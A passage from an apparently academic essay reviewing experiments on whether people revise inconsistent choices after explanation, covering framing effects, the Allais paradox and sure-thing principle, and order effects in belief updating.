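Once a student had made all her choices, the researchers showed her each conflicting pair on one screen, and told her at the top that she had chosen a different option in each question. She then had to say whether the situations were "different enough that it makes sense to have different choices". If she thought they were, the researchers asked why and left her choices alone. If she thought the choices should match, they asked which one better represented her preference. She could pick either option, keep both choices after all, or swap them. She had to preview and confirm any change before it took effect.

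The researchers then looked for cycles, in which a student preferred one plan to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. They invited her to rank the plans or tick a box to decline. Then they went through the remaining conflicts and cycles once more. Two to four weeks later, 237 students returned, made all the choices again and repeated the whole procedure.

Students might revise their choices just because somebody asked about them. To check this, the researchers also asked, as a placebo, about a random quarter of the pairs on which each student had already been consistent. Students who came twice revised conflicting choices towards consistency 46.0% of the time and gave up consistent choices only 1.9% of the time.

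The table gives the share of possible conflicts that these 237 students actually had.

| Principle | Start of session 1 | End of session 1 | Start of session 2 | End of session 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six together | 22.4% | 11.0% | 15.1% | 8.4% |
| Two-stage and one-stage gambles get the same choice | 26.1% | 10.4% | 18.3% | 8.9% |
| Turning down a safe option earlier makes no difference | 13.9% | 17.2% | 11.8% | 14.2% |

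The full sample, including students who came only once, went from 20.1% to 9.2% in the first session. Among those who came twice, cycles fell further, from 38.1% of the possible number to 5.3%.

The exception is the bottom row of the table, which covers the choices at 50. Students sometimes made these choices in isolation and sometimes as part of a plan in which they had also turned down the safe portfolio at 35. Many students who chose differently in the two cases continued to do so. An earlier draft, Benjamin (2020), linked this to regret, while the 2021 revision suggests that people may compare their outcomes with the safe sum they gave up. A simple model of that idea predicts that giving up the safe sum makes people take more risk. But about as many students became more cautious as became bolder, so nobody has a good explanation yet.

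Benjamin and colleagues interpret most of the original conflicts as mistakes, and the students' reasons partly support this. When students revised a choice, they said 45.7% of the time that their first choice had been a mistake. Another 38.4% of the time they picked "Answering all of these questions made me change what I want". The researchers take that answer as a sign that students had come to understand their preferences better. The questions could also have created a preference, in which case different questions might have created a different one.

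The researchers tested whether students reached the same choices after reconsidering in two sessions a few weeks apart. If the procedure uncovers settled preferences, a student's final choices should agree across sessions more often than her initial choices do. They did, but not by much: agreement was 68.1% for initial choices and 72.2% for final choices, where choosing at random would give 49.2%. Most students faced different sums of money in the second session, which would legitimately lower agreement. But among those who faced the same sums both times, agreement still rose only from 72.5% to 77.7%, so more than a fifth of their final choices differed between sessions.

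This means that removing conflicts within a session is much easier than producing a lasting verdict. Presentation may not have caused the differences, since people may waver on close calls for many reasons. Benjamin and colleagues had expected the students to revise towards the answers they gave in the simpler formats, and were surprised to find no sign of it.

### Arguing for and against consistency

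Benjamin and colleagues deliberately gave their students no arguments, but a good explanation would include some. McKenzie and colleagues describe three experiments in which participants read arguments about whether equivalent descriptions deserve the same response. If this principle, called description invariance, is as compelling as many researchers believe, people should be more willing to accept it when they understand it better.

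In one experiment, participants considered a patient deciding whether to have a new treatment. Her doctor could tell her either that it cures 80% of patients or that 20% remain sick, and a pie chart made it obvious that these were the same result. Participants judged whether letting the doctor's wording influence her would be a mistake or in her best interest. Beforehand, some read that it would be a mistake because the outcome is the same either way. Some read that the wording could help her, because speakers tend to use negative terms for results they consider bad. Others read both arguments or neither. Just over half of participants thought being influenced was in the patient's best interest, and the arguments made no significant difference.

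In another experiment, participants rated how lean or fatty some ground beef was compared with other beef on the market, once after reading that it was "85% lean" and once after reading that it was "15% fat". The two ratings differed for 45% of participants. The researchers then showed everyone the two descriptions side by side, told them that only the wording differed and offered them the chance to change their ratings. Only 15% of participants did so, mostly to make the ratings match, so at least two thirds of those with conflicting ratings left them as they were.

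Participants also rated how reasonable it was to respond differently to the two descriptions, on an 11-point scale with its midpoint at 6. People whose own ratings had differed averaged 6.4, just on the "reasonable" side, while those whose ratings had matched averaged 3.3. Everyone then read an argument for consistency and one against it, after which only 2% changed their ratings of the beef. If anything, the arguments made description invariance slightly less popular. The average reasonableness rating rose from 4.7 to 5.4, mainly because people who had been consistent became more tolerant of those who had not.

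The last experiment used a slightly modified disease problem. Participants read both versions, and 71% chose the sure programme when the text was about saving lives, compared with 55% when it was about deaths. About 20% showed the framing effect in their own answers. When they saw the versions together, these people again found it more reasonable than the others did to answer the two versions differently, with averages of 1.3 and 0.1 on a scale from −3 to 3.

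The arguments were about values. One was that only the outcomes and their probabilities matter, so the same programme deserves the same choice under any description. The other was that a person can reasonably want to guarantee some survivors, or to keep open the chance that everyone survives, and that different descriptions may bring out different goals. Participants' views of what was reasonable hardly changed. These results cover only the 53% who correctly answered a fairly hard comprehension question about the arguments, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain why the arguments had so little effect. We know little about the participants who answered incorrectly.

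McKenzie and colleagues rightly warn that the size and direction of these effects could depend on how they worded the arguments. A more serious limitation for premise 3 is that, for the disease problem, they report what participants thought of giving different answers, but not whether anyone changed their choice of programme after reading the arguments. Someone can think it reasonable to give two different answers and still settle on one when they have to choose.

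### Why the experiments disagree

The two sets of results differ, but by less than their headline figures suggest. Benjamin's students made a conflicting pair consistent 46.0% of the times they faced one, compared with at most a third of the people with conflicting beef ratings when they saw the descriptions together. The fall from 22.4% to 8.4% also took two sessions with two rounds of questions about conflicts in each, while the beef participants got one chance to revise before the arguments and one after.

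The rest of the gap probably has more than one cause, and the type of task seems to me the most important. In many of the retirement conflicts, students had to multiply probabilities to see that two formats were equivalent. Seeing the formats together may reveal a mistake in the multiplication, much as everyone in Tversky and Kahneman's study chose the better pair of gambles once the researchers had added up the totals. Matching "85% lean" with "15% fat" takes one subtraction, and the researchers had already told participants that the descriptions were equivalent, so arithmetic errors don't explain why their ratings still differed.

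None of the seven retirement formats described the same outcome as a gain in one place and a loss in another. Benjamin's procedure shows that second thoughts can remove many conflicts between formats, but it does not test wording like "saved" and "die". The one principle that resisted second thoughts was about whether a sum given up in the past should affect a later choice, which a person might care about even after understanding everything. If the hospital director rejected the plan because a 37.5% rise in deaths sounded like more people than it was, the full table should correct that impression. If she rejected it because she believes a hospital must not make heart surgery deadlier, the retirement results are a poor guide to what she will do.

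Another possible cause is pressure to please the experimenter. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that the word "but" in their message hinted at an error, and they recommend "and" for future studies. They had also given matching options the same labels in different formats, which may have told students which choices were supposed to agree. The placebos only partly address this concern. The message above a consistent pair contained no "but", so the 1.9% shows that people do not revise merely because someone asks, but not how many revise because someone implies they made a mistake. Hardly any students said they had chosen what they thought the experimenters wanted, though people are not always aware of doing this or willing to admit it.

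McKenzie's participants may instead have felt free to keep their answers after reading an argument that different answers are reasonable. But in the beef experiment, most people with conflicting ratings had already declined to change them before reading any arguments, so the argument cannot explain that result.

It also matters whether the wording carried information. It probably did in the beef and medical experiments, where people who stood by different responses may have been reacting sensibly to that information. Their answers are therefore not good evidence for premise 3. The retirement formats spelled out every payoff and probability, so people could infer little more from the choice of format.

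The disease problem is therefore the best evidence here that a framing effect can survive second thoughts. About a fifth of McKenzie's participants and about a fifth of LeBoeuf and Shafir's students showed the effect in their own answers. Those who showed it were also the most inclined to call it reasonable, and a fair argument against it did not change their minds. Premise 3 only has to hold for some people and some questions, so I think it is more likely true than false, though for a much smaller share of people than the original 50-point gap suggests. None of these experiments tested it directly. To do that, researchers would give two groups the same full explanation of a hard choice, including the objections and the alternative wording, and vary only which description came first and was used throughout. They would then compare the groups' final verdicts, allowing "undecided" as an answer.

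## One principle explained in different ways: the sure-thing principle

McKenzie and colleagues gave participants arguments for and against a principle, and hardly anyone changed their answer. Economists have run the same kind of test for much longer on the sure-thing principle. They let people violate it, explain what is wrong or right about doing so, and ask them to choose again.

The *sure-thing principle* is the rule that an outcome identical under both options should not affect the choice between them. If two lotteries pay the same when a coin lands tails, a person choosing between them only has to compare what they pay on heads. Leonard Savage, an American statistician, made this an axiom of his theory of rational choice. At a conference on risk in Paris in May 1952, the French economist Maurice Allais asked Savage to make imaginary choices, and his answers violated the axiom.

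### The Allais choices

*The Allais paradox* (Mongin, 2019) gives the best-known example, with amounts in millions of francs. It involves two choices, one between A and B and the other between C and D.

- A: 100 million for certain.
- B: a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing.
- C: an 11% chance of 100 million, otherwise nothing.
- D: a 10% chance of 500 million, otherwise nothing.

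Many people pick A and D. A makes them rich for certain, while B carries a small risk of leaving them with nothing. They will probably win nothing with either C or D, so it seems well worth giving up one percentage point of probability for D's prize, which is five times as large.

But nobody can pick A and D and still follow expected utility theory. On that theory, a person assigns a utility u to each prize, weights it by its probability and takes the option with the highest total. Preferring A to B means that

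u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.89 u(100) + 0.01 u(0),

and taking 0.89 u(100) from both sides leaves

0.11 u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0).

Preferring D to C means that

0.10 u(500) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(100) + 0.89 u(0),

and taking 0.89 u(0) from both sides leaves

0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(100).

The two results contradict each other whatever the utilities are, so this isn't a matter of how cautious someone is.

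Mongin argues that Allais meant the example to be about "the rational man", not "the real man", although economists usually cite it as evidence that people do not behave as the theory predicts. Allais thought that prudent people had good reasons for choosing A and D. Mongin takes Allais's phrase "experimental definition of rationality" to mean that experiments should collect people's considered judgements as well as their choices, and that a rule gains authority when people who have shown themselves to be rational endorse it. This is close to endorsement after explanation, applied to a principle instead of an action.

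### Savage's hundred tickets

In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) recalls that he immediately preferred the options corresponding to A and D. He then imagined drawing one of 100 numbered tickets. With the prizes above, his table looks like this.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
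| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

If one of tickets 12 to 100 is drawn, A pays the same as B, and C pays the same as D. By the sure-thing principle, those tickets should not affect either choice. Without the last column, the top two rows are identical to the bottom two, so anyone who prefers A to B should prefer C to D. Savage asked himself what he would want if he knew the ticket was one of the first eleven, decided he would take the certain prize, and switched from D to C.

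He still felt the pull of his original answers, but thought he had "corrected an error". He wrote that preferences are subjective, so in one important sense they cannot be wrong, but "in a different, more subtle sense they can be".

Savage's reaction to the sure-thing principle may not be typical, because he was explaining his own axiom to himself and his theory depended on his accepting it. If everybody reacted as he did, the principle would be a clear example of endorsement after explanation.

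His table also specifies which tickets win under each option, which the percentages do not. Suppose C pays on tickets 1 to 11, as before, but D pays on tickets 12 to 21. The odds are the same, but C and D no longer match A and B ticket by ticket, so the sure-thing principle does not connect the two choices. To apply Savage's argument to Allais's percentages, a person must also accept that only the odds matter, not which tickets win which prizes.

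Someone who hates regret may reject that claim, because if D pays on different tickets from C, she may take C and win nothing when D would have paid 500 million. On Savage's tickets, however, regret gives her no reason to treat the two choices differently, because B falls short of A on ticket 1 by the same amount as D falls short of C.

The table also lists A's single certain prize in three separate cells. Psychologists call this event splitting, and one of the two experiments in *The effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox* tests how it affects these choices.

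Mongin notes that early decision theorists often confused the sure-thing principle with *independence*, a condition about odds. Independence requires that someone who prefers one lottery to another still prefer it after both are mixed in the same proportion with the same third lottery. The two are not mathematically equivalent. Later experimenters have tested both, along with a third version, and readers can easily mistake a result about one for a result about another.

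### Reading the opposing argument

In the classic experiment, published in 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked 29 people to make hypothetical Allais-type choices. Those who had broken the sure-thing principle then read an argument for it, and those who had complied read an argument for Allais's position. When everyone chose again, breaking the principle was still the most common pattern. Few people revised their answers, according to Nielsen and Rehbeck's *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022).

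This was weak evidence for Allais because there were so few participants and no money was at stake, but nobody ran a larger test of the same design for almost half a century.

### Endorsing a rule before applying it

Nielsen and Rehbeck reversed the procedure by asking people about general rules before they made any choices. They define a mistake as a violation that a person would not maintain once she understood "the full implications of the axiom and their choices", so their experiment is almost a direct test of endorsement after explanation.

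Their 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, saw 18 rules one at a time. Coloured circles stood for lotteries that paid between $0 and $30, and each rule specified what to choose given an earlier choice. Six rules were standard axioms. Another six were their opposites, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, choose C over A". The remaining six linked unrelated lotteries and had no rationale. For each rule, participants said whether they wanted it to choose for them or would rather choose for themselves. Endorsing a bad rule could reduce their pay.

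On average, about 85% endorsed each axiom and about 10% endorsed each opposite. Participants then made 33 choices between lotteries. Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked many of these lotteries because people tend to break the axioms on them. Endorsing an axiom did not make people more likely to follow it. Finally, whenever participants had broken a rule they had endorsed, they saw the rule and their choices together, with an explanation of the conflict. They could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or change nothing.

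Two of the axioms resemble the sure-thing principle. One is independence, which 83% of participants endorsed. Of those, 75% broke it at least once, producing 96 violations. They changed their choices to fit the axiom in 34% of these cases, dropped the axiom in 16%, and changed neither in 47%.

The other axiom, *branch independence*, is closer to Savage's idea. If both lotteries contain the same component with the same probability, replacing that component in both with something else should not change the choice. Of the participants, 82% endorsed this axiom, and 24% of those broke it on the single question that tested it. Of these 22 people, 12 changed their choices, nine left the conflict as it was, one made a change that did not remove it, and none resolved it by dropping the rule.

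Twelve corrections and no rejections seem to support Savage, though the numbers are small. The larger online version of the experiment, which concentrated on independence, supports him less. Its 500 participants endorsed independence more often than its opposite, by 75% to 25%. But participants who endorsed a rule and then broke it responded in much the same way whether the rule was independence or its absurd opposite. They changed their choices to fit the rule in 31% of cases for both, and dropped the rule in 24% of cases for independence and 22% for the opposite. At least online, then, changing choices to fit a rule is poor evidence that people have seen the rule's merits.

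The more reflective participants didn't side with Savage either. Nielsen and Rehbeck gave everyone a test of resisting tempting wrong answers. Among people who scored below average, 36% changed their choices to fit independence and 17% dropped the rule, compared with 27% and 30% of those who scored above average. The difference between the groups is small enough to be chance. If careful thought led people to accept the axiom, one would expect the higher scorers to change their choices more often and drop the rule less often.

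### Opposing arguments again, with real money

In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026), Herweg, Hippel and colleagues contrast Nielsen and Rehbeck's abstract rules with the approach of the economists Humphrey and Kruse, who explained the principle using the particular choices people had made. In 2024, Humphrey and Kruse published a repeat of Slovic and Tversky's test with 147 people, who knew that one of their choices would be selected at random and paid out.

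They displayed each lottery as a strip of tickets numbered from 1 to 100. Tickets 26 to 100 paid the same under both options, so this tested the sure-thing principle itself, not just a rule about odds. Participants in effect had Savage's table from the start, and 60 of them still broke the principle while 87 followed it.

Everyone then saw their two choices again, with an argument for the position they had not taken. Participants read in the instructions that the argument was the view of some economists, that there were no right or wrong answers, and that they did not have to follow it. After reading the argument, 32 of the 60 people who had broken the principle complied with it, and 33 of the 87 who had complied broke it. The number who complied therefore went from 87 to 86.

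Despite this near-perfect balance, one argument moved 65 of the 147 people (44%) from one side of the principle to the other. It also changed which violations people committed. Beforehand, they had broken the principle in both directions at broadly similar rates. Afterwards, 50 people chose the safer lottery in the first pair and the riskier one in the second, as Allais would have recommended, while only 11 did the reverse. No one has a good argument for the reverse pattern, and 16 people gave it up after reading the case for the principle. Explanation therefore removed many of these unsupported violations, but it also added violations of the kind Allais gave reasons for.

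Of the participants who read the argument for the principle, 53% followed its recommendation, compared with 36% of those who read the argument for Allais. This difference is some evidence that participants were not just humouring the experimenters, since one would then expect both arguments to work equally well. It is not decisive, because the two groups had already shown that they think differently.

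The greater limitation for our purposes is that everyone heard only one side. The best available explanation would include both arguments, and a person who switched after hearing one might have switched back after hearing the other. Kruse tested this in a 2022 doctoral thesis by giving some people only the argument against their own choice and others both arguments. The two groups were about equally likely to switch. That makes it less likely that a one-sided explanation caused all the switching, though it does not show whether the same person would decide the same way after either explanation.

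### Removing the absurd rules

Nielsen and Rehbeck had added the opposite rules to check that people were not endorsing everything they were shown. Benjamin and colleagues, who ran the retirement experiment, were among those who suspected that these rules made the axioms look better than they would have alone. Critics also objected that Nielsen and Rehbeck had let people revise only if they had endorsed an axiom and then broken it, so the count left out anyone who rejected an axiom from the start and broke it deliberately.

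Herweg and colleagues redesigned the experiment to answer these criticisms and ran it at the University of Bonn in November 2022. They presented four axioms, including branch independence, without any opposites. They called the axioms "choice assistants" instead of rules, partly because they worried that German students might feel obliged to follow a rule, and illustrated each one with ice cream. At the end, everyone reviewed all their choices relating to each axiom at once, whether or not there was a conflict. The screen showed what the assistant would have chosen, but did not describe anyone as inconsistent.

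The main analysis covers 237 people and four axioms, or 948 cases. Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the axiom and choosing in line with it, and as intentional if the person ended up rejecting the axiom and still violating it. Of the 240 cases that fitted one of these definitions, about 70% were intentional. For branch independence alone, 58 of 64 cases (90.6%) were intentional.

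This is almost the reverse of what Nielsen and Rehbeck found, but much of the difference comes from whom Herweg and colleagues counted. Most of the 58 people had never endorsed branch independence. When Herweg and colleagues left those people out, the intentional share fell to 62.5%, or ten people against six, a difference small enough that it could easily be chance.

It is also debatable whether the people who never endorsed the axiom rejected it, since they only declined to let a choice assistant decide for them. Nielsen and Rehbeck acknowledge that in this kind of experiment, a person may decline because she likes making her own decisions, expects to follow the axiom anyway, or does not understand it. If she then breaks the axiom and changes nothing, Herweg's method counts the violation as intentional, although she may never have understood what she was declining.

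The lotteries raise another difficulty. This is one of the two sets that Herweg and colleagues used to test branch independence, with the options labelled E to H.

| | Tickets 1–20 | Tickets 21–50 | Tickets 51–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | €15 | €15 | €15 |
| F | €0 | €24 | €15 |
| G | €0 | €0 | €15 |
| H | €0 | €24 | €0 |

People chose between E and F, and separately between G and H. E and F both pay €15 on tickets 51 to 100. If we replace that €15 with nothing, as Savage would, F becomes H, and E becomes a lottery that pays €15 on tickets 1 to 50. G offers the same odds as that lottery but pays on tickets 51 to 100. Someone who picks E and H therefore breaks a rule about odds without breaking the sure-thing principle.

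She may also have a sensible reason. If she takes E and ticket 30 is drawn, she gets €15 and learns that F would have paid €24. If she takes G instead, the same draw gives her nothing and she learns that H would have paid €24. Herweg and colleagues chose the lotteries for this property because they wanted people to be able to see a reason for breaking the axiom. Their result is good evidence that some people knowingly care about regret, but weaker evidence that people reject Savage's principle, because these choices need not violate it.

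### What changed between the experiments

The fairest comparison between the two studies of abstract rules is among people who endorsed branch independence and then broke it. The numbers in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Nielsen and Rehbeck | Herweg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsed the rule at first | 82% | 40% |
| Endorsed it and then broke it | 22 people | 41 people |
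| Kept the rule and corrected their choices | 12 | 6 |
| Dropped the rule and went on breaking it | 0 | 10 |
| Anything else | 10 | 25 |

More than half of Nielsen and Rehbeck's group corrected themselves, compared with about one in seven of Herweg's. That gap is too large to be due to chance. If the two explanations had the same content, the gap would strongly support premise 3, that a person's verdict can depend on the presentation.

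But their content differed. Herweg's lotteries showed people when they would regret a choice, and regret is a reason for choosing one lottery over another. Nielsen and Rehbeck gave only prizes and percentages, so people could not tell what the other lottery would have paid on the same draw. Nielsen and Rehbeck also told people that their choices were inconsistent with the rule, whereas Herweg's participants had to work this out. Humphrey and Kruse gave people an explicit argument, which the other teams did not. A defender of the standard can therefore say that people reached different verdicts because they had heard different reasons.

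The absurd rules are harder to dismiss in this way. Learning that some other rule is silly gives nobody a reason to adopt branch independence, but it may make branch independence look like the answer the experimenters wanted. Unfortunately, when Herweg and colleagues removed the absurd rules, they also changed the name, the language and most of the pictures. Both teams used the same picture for only one axiom, transitivity, which requires someone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C as well. Endorsement of transitivity was 83% in Ohio and 68% in Bonn, while endorsement of branch independence fell from 82% to 40%. So the new description of branch independence probably accounts for a good part of its drop, and the removal of the absurd rules for at most a modest part.

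Herweg and colleagues did make one comparison that kept the content the same. Of the 237 people, 122 saw each pair of lotteries as a matrix like the one above, with the prizes for the same tickets one above the other. The other 115 saw a list for each lottery, giving every prize with its ticket numbers and probability. A reader could reconstruct either display from the other. Earlier experiments had found that people are much less swayed by regret when they read a list, because they have to search for what the other lottery would have paid.

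This time the display made no systematic difference. The two groups broke the axioms at similar rates at first, and their rates of endorsing and breaking them were also similar after revision. This is only mild evidence against premise 3, because with groups of this size, a true difference of ten percentage points in how many people break an axiom could easily go undetected. The groups also differed only in how the lotteries were displayed, and everyone read the same explanation of the axioms.

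To check whether Nielsen and Rehbeck's display explained their result, Herweg and colleagues recruited another 112 people and showed them the lotteries in that format, with prizes listed in increasing order alongside their probabilities and without ticket numbers, but kept the rest of the procedure the same. For branch independence, 86.5% of the violations they could classify were intentional, compared with 90.6% before. The display therefore probably doesn't explain the difference between the two studies. They did not bring back the absurd rules, the word "rule" or Nielsen and Rehbeck's way of handling revisions, so any of these might be responsible.

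The same check did have a large effect on another axiom. In one problem, both lotteries gave a 20% chance of €30, but the better one gave a 42% chance of €9 and a 38% chance of nothing, while the worse one gave a 38% chance of €9 and a 42% chance of nothing. When the lotteries were written this way, the better one was obvious, and none of the 112 people chose the worse one in this problem or a similar one. When they were written with ticket numbers, 52% of the 237 people chose the worse one at least once. The tickets were arranged so that the better lottery paid nothing on tickets 81 to 100, where the worse one paid €30. When people reviewed these choices, about as many kept them as corrected them.

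Removing the ticket numbers also removes the information that a person worried about regret would want, so this is not a pure presentation effect either. It does show that the clearest explanation can be hard to choose, because the short list makes it obvious which lottery has better odds but hides how the prizes line up, while the tickets show how the prizes line up but make the odds harder to see. An explainer could show both, and could also combine the general rule, its application to the person's own choices and the best argument against it, but she would still have to decide what to present first. Nielsen and Rehbeck asked about the rule first so that people who later broke it would in effect "give themselves advice", whereas Humphrey and Kruse's participants committed themselves to a choice before anyone mentioned a principle.

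## The order of cases and arguments

An *order effect* is a change in judgement caused by the order in which a person meets the same items. Suppose the hospital director hears the case for the budget plan and then the case against it. She would have heard the same arguments if the speakers had gone in the opposite order, so we don't have to settle whether the two versions convey the same thing, as we do with "saved" and "die". If her final verdict still depends on who spoke first, premise 3 is true of her.

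This only works if she gives her verdict after hearing everything. Many of the best-known experiments on moral judgement do not meet that condition, so they are weaker evidence for premise 3 than they seem.

### Why order should not matter

The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. By Bayes' rule, a person who learns the evidence should multiply her odds on the claim by this ratio. Suppose the director starts with a probability of 0.5, or odds of 1 to 1, that the plan will save lives overall. An argument for the plan with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises her odds to 3 to 1, or a probability of 0.75. An argument against it with a ratio of 1/3 then brings her odds back to 1 to 1, or 0.5. If she hears the argument against the plan first, her odds fall to 1 to 3, or 0.25, and the argument for it brings them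 back to 1 to 1, or 0.5.

Multiplication gives the same product in any order, so the result holds for any number of arguments of any strength. If two arguments overlap, the later one adds less than it would alone, but the total is the same in either order.

One exception is that an advocate may open with what she thinks is her best point, so a listener who knows this can learn something from the order. A good explanation would deal with this as it deals with wording, by stating which arguments are strongest. *Order Effects in Bayesian Updates* (2021) shows another exception, in which a Bayesian can answer two questions differently depending on their order if she believes they are correlated, presumably because settling one gives her evidence about the other. Neither exception applies to a person who already has a fixed set of evidence and has drawn all the conclusions she can from its order.

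### The belief-adjustment model

In 1992 the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed the *belief-adjustment model*, in which a person treats her current belief as a starting point and adjusts it with each new item. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) gives the version for judging whether a claim is true:

C_k = C_{k−1} + w_k × s(e_k)

Here C_k is her degree of belief, between 0 and 1, after the kth item of evidence. s(e_k) is the strength of that item on its own, and ranges from −1 for the strongest evidence against the claim to 1 for the strongest evidence in favour. The weight w_k is C_{k−1} if the item counts against the claim, and 1 − C_{k−1} if it counts in favour.

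So an argument against a claim lowers belief more in someone who believes it strongly, and an argument in favour raises belief more in someone who doubts it. Wang, Zhang and Johnson (2000), in *Human Belief Revision and the Order Effect*, call this a contrast effect and attribute the model's order effects to it. The full model also has two constants for a person's sensitivity to negative and positive evidence. Setting both to 1, which means full sensitivity, gives the weights above.

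Suppose a person starts at 0.5 and hears one argument of strength 0.5 on each side. If she hears the argument in favour first, she rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The argument against then has a weight of 0.75, so she falls to 0.75 − 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. In the opposite order, she falls to 0.25 and then rises to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625.

| | Start | After one argument | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
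| Bayes' rule, "for" first | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Bayes' rule, "against" first | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Belief adjustment, "for" first | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Belief adjustment, "against" first | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.625 |

The two methods don't differ until the second argument. If the director endorses any plan she thinks is more likely than not to save lives, she rejects this one when she hears the arguments in one order and endorses it when she hears them in the other.

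In general, if the argument in favour has strength a and the argument against has strength b, the gap between the two final beliefs is a × b, whatever the person believed to begin with. Two arguments of strength 0.1 produce a gap of 0.01, while two of strength 0.8 produce a gap of 0.64. This is troubling for the standard, because the best explanation of a hard choice would contain the strongest arguments on both sides, and so would produce the largest order effect. When both arguments favour the same side, the model predicts no order effect.

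The formula describes people who revise their belief after each item, and for them the last item weighs most. Hogarth and Einhorn predicted that the first item would weigh most when the material is short and simple and people give a single judgement at the end. For complex material, they expected the last item to weigh most even when people give a single judgement at the end, because people who cannot hold everything in memory judge item by item instead.

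### How the predictions have fared

Early tests supported the model. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports that people gave more weight to later evidence when the items conflicted, and that this effect was larger the more the items differed in value. The effect persisted after training designed to help people understand the task.

Training with feedback worked better. Wang and colleagues had 140 undergraduates play a naval officer who must decide whether an approaching aircraft is friendly, using its route and its reply to a warning. Before any practice, students who got the reassuring clue first and the worrying one second put the chance that it was friendly at 41.9 out of 100 on average, while those who got the same clues in reverse put it at 50.8. The students then practised in blocks of 36 trials and could find out each aircraft's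 true identity. By the third block, the order effect had disappeared. The hospital director doesn't get this kind of feedback, since she approves a budget once a year and never finds out what the alternative would have done.

The model also treats everyone as the same kind of reasoner, which may be wrong. Sarnoff (2025), in *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, had participants guess a hidden state from four signals, each correct with a known probability, and report their belief after every one. In the key sequences, one signal conflicted with the other three. If each signal is 80% reliable, Bayes' rule gives a final belief of 94% wherever the conflicting signal appears. Most participants showed almost no order effect. But for a quarter to a third of participants, the final belief was between 25 and 57 percentage points lower when the conflicting signal came last, and they often ended up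 favouring the state that the evidence as a whole counted against. An average over the whole group would have hidden this split. Premise 3 requires only that some people's verdicts shift, as they did in this minority.

Sarnoff also found another, widespread presentation effect. Participants ended up with more extreme beliefs when they worked through the signals themselves than when they started from a stated probability summarising the same information. The gap reached 15 percentage points in some conditions among people whom order did not affect. So an AI system that walks the director through the evidence may leave her more confident than one that gives her an equivalent summary and then adds the latest findings.

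*The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* offers a rival account of why the last item counts for more. It compares people's estimates after mirror-image sequences of eight coloured beads, and attributes the greater influence of late beads to people giving too little weight to what they believed before. Suppose someone shrinks the logarithm of her odds by a fifth before adding each new item. With the likelihood ratios of 3 and 1/3 from earlier, she ends at a probability of about 0.45 if the argument against comes last and 0.55 if it comes first. Unlike Hogarth and Einhorn's model, this account predicts an order effect even when two unequal arguments favour the same side.

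The test closest to a real explanation is a mock trial. In *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, Qiao and Lagnado (2025) gave 159 people a summary of a criminal case with four pieces of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence. Some judged the probability of guilt after each piece, and their average final estimate was 67% when the prosecution came last and 48% when the defence did. Their guilty verdicts shifted too. Others gave a judgement only after each complete set of four, and the order made no detectable difference. Hogarth and Einhorn had predicted that the side presented last would have the advantage in both groups, because legal evidence is complex.

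Qiao and Lagnado suggest that people who wait can combine all the evidence into a single story, so that its order matters less. In a second study, 93 people judged the first side's evidence piece by piece and the other side's all at once. The averages were 61% with the prosecution last and 55% with the defence last, a difference that could be due to chance. With fewer than 50 people in each group, the study could have missed a real effect of several points.

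Qiao and Lagnado also asked the people who judged piece by piece how likely each piece of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if she were innocent. At each step, their new probability of guilt was close to what Bayes' rule gives from these estimates and their previous probability, so they were not obviously reasoning badly. But the two groups still ended up 19 points apart, so their estimates must have differed with the order. People seem to have found the same evidence stronger when it came later. This matters for the standard because if the director were in that position and looked back over her reasoning, each step would seem sound and she would have no inconsistency to notice.

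The director should read the whole explanation before forming a view, but she may not be able to hold off that long, because a reader can form an opinion without being asked for one.

### When the first description lingers

The order of two descriptions can affect people's attitudes even when the second adds no new facts. *When Good Is Stickier Than Bad* (Sparks and Ledgerwood, 2017) summarises earlier experiments by Ledgerwood and Boydstun in which people read about a threat to 600 lives, with the options described first in terms of lives lost and then lives saved, or the other way round. Attitudes changed less when lives lost came first. People also took longer to convert a negative description into a positive one than the reverse.

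Sparks and Ledgerwood then ran five studies to find out whether negative descriptions always stick. They separated possible losses from possible gains. A shop that charges 10 cents for a bag creates a possible loss, which it can describe as paying the charge or avoiding it. A shop that takes 10 cents off for customers who bring their own bag creates a possible gain, which it can describe as getting the discount or missing it. The negative description always stuck more for losses, while the positive one stuck more for gains, but only in unfamiliar situations.

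Deaths in a hospital are losses, so these results imply that the director's view will be harder to change if she sees the deaths row of the budget table before the survivors row. This adds to the difficulty Lawson and colleagues raised about showing her both rows, because their participants tended to make their second answer consistent with their first.

The lasting effect of first descriptions need not conflict with last arguments counting most. A second argument gives a person something new to respond to, while a second description only gives her another way to look at what she already knows and may feel she has already dealt with.

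### Switch and Push

The most familiar order effects in moral judgement involve runaway trolleys. In the *Switch* case, a trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the *Push* case, the only way to save the five is to push one person into the trolley's path. Most people approve of diverting the trolley but disapprove of pushing the person.

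Mihailov, Hannikainen and Wiegmann (2023), in *Sacrificing objects instead of persons*, asked 162 people whether the agent should act in each case, on a scale from 1 to 6. People who had just judged Push rated Switch 0.6 standard deviations lower than people who judged Switch first. The order hardly changed ratings of Push. Earlier studies had found the same asymmetry.

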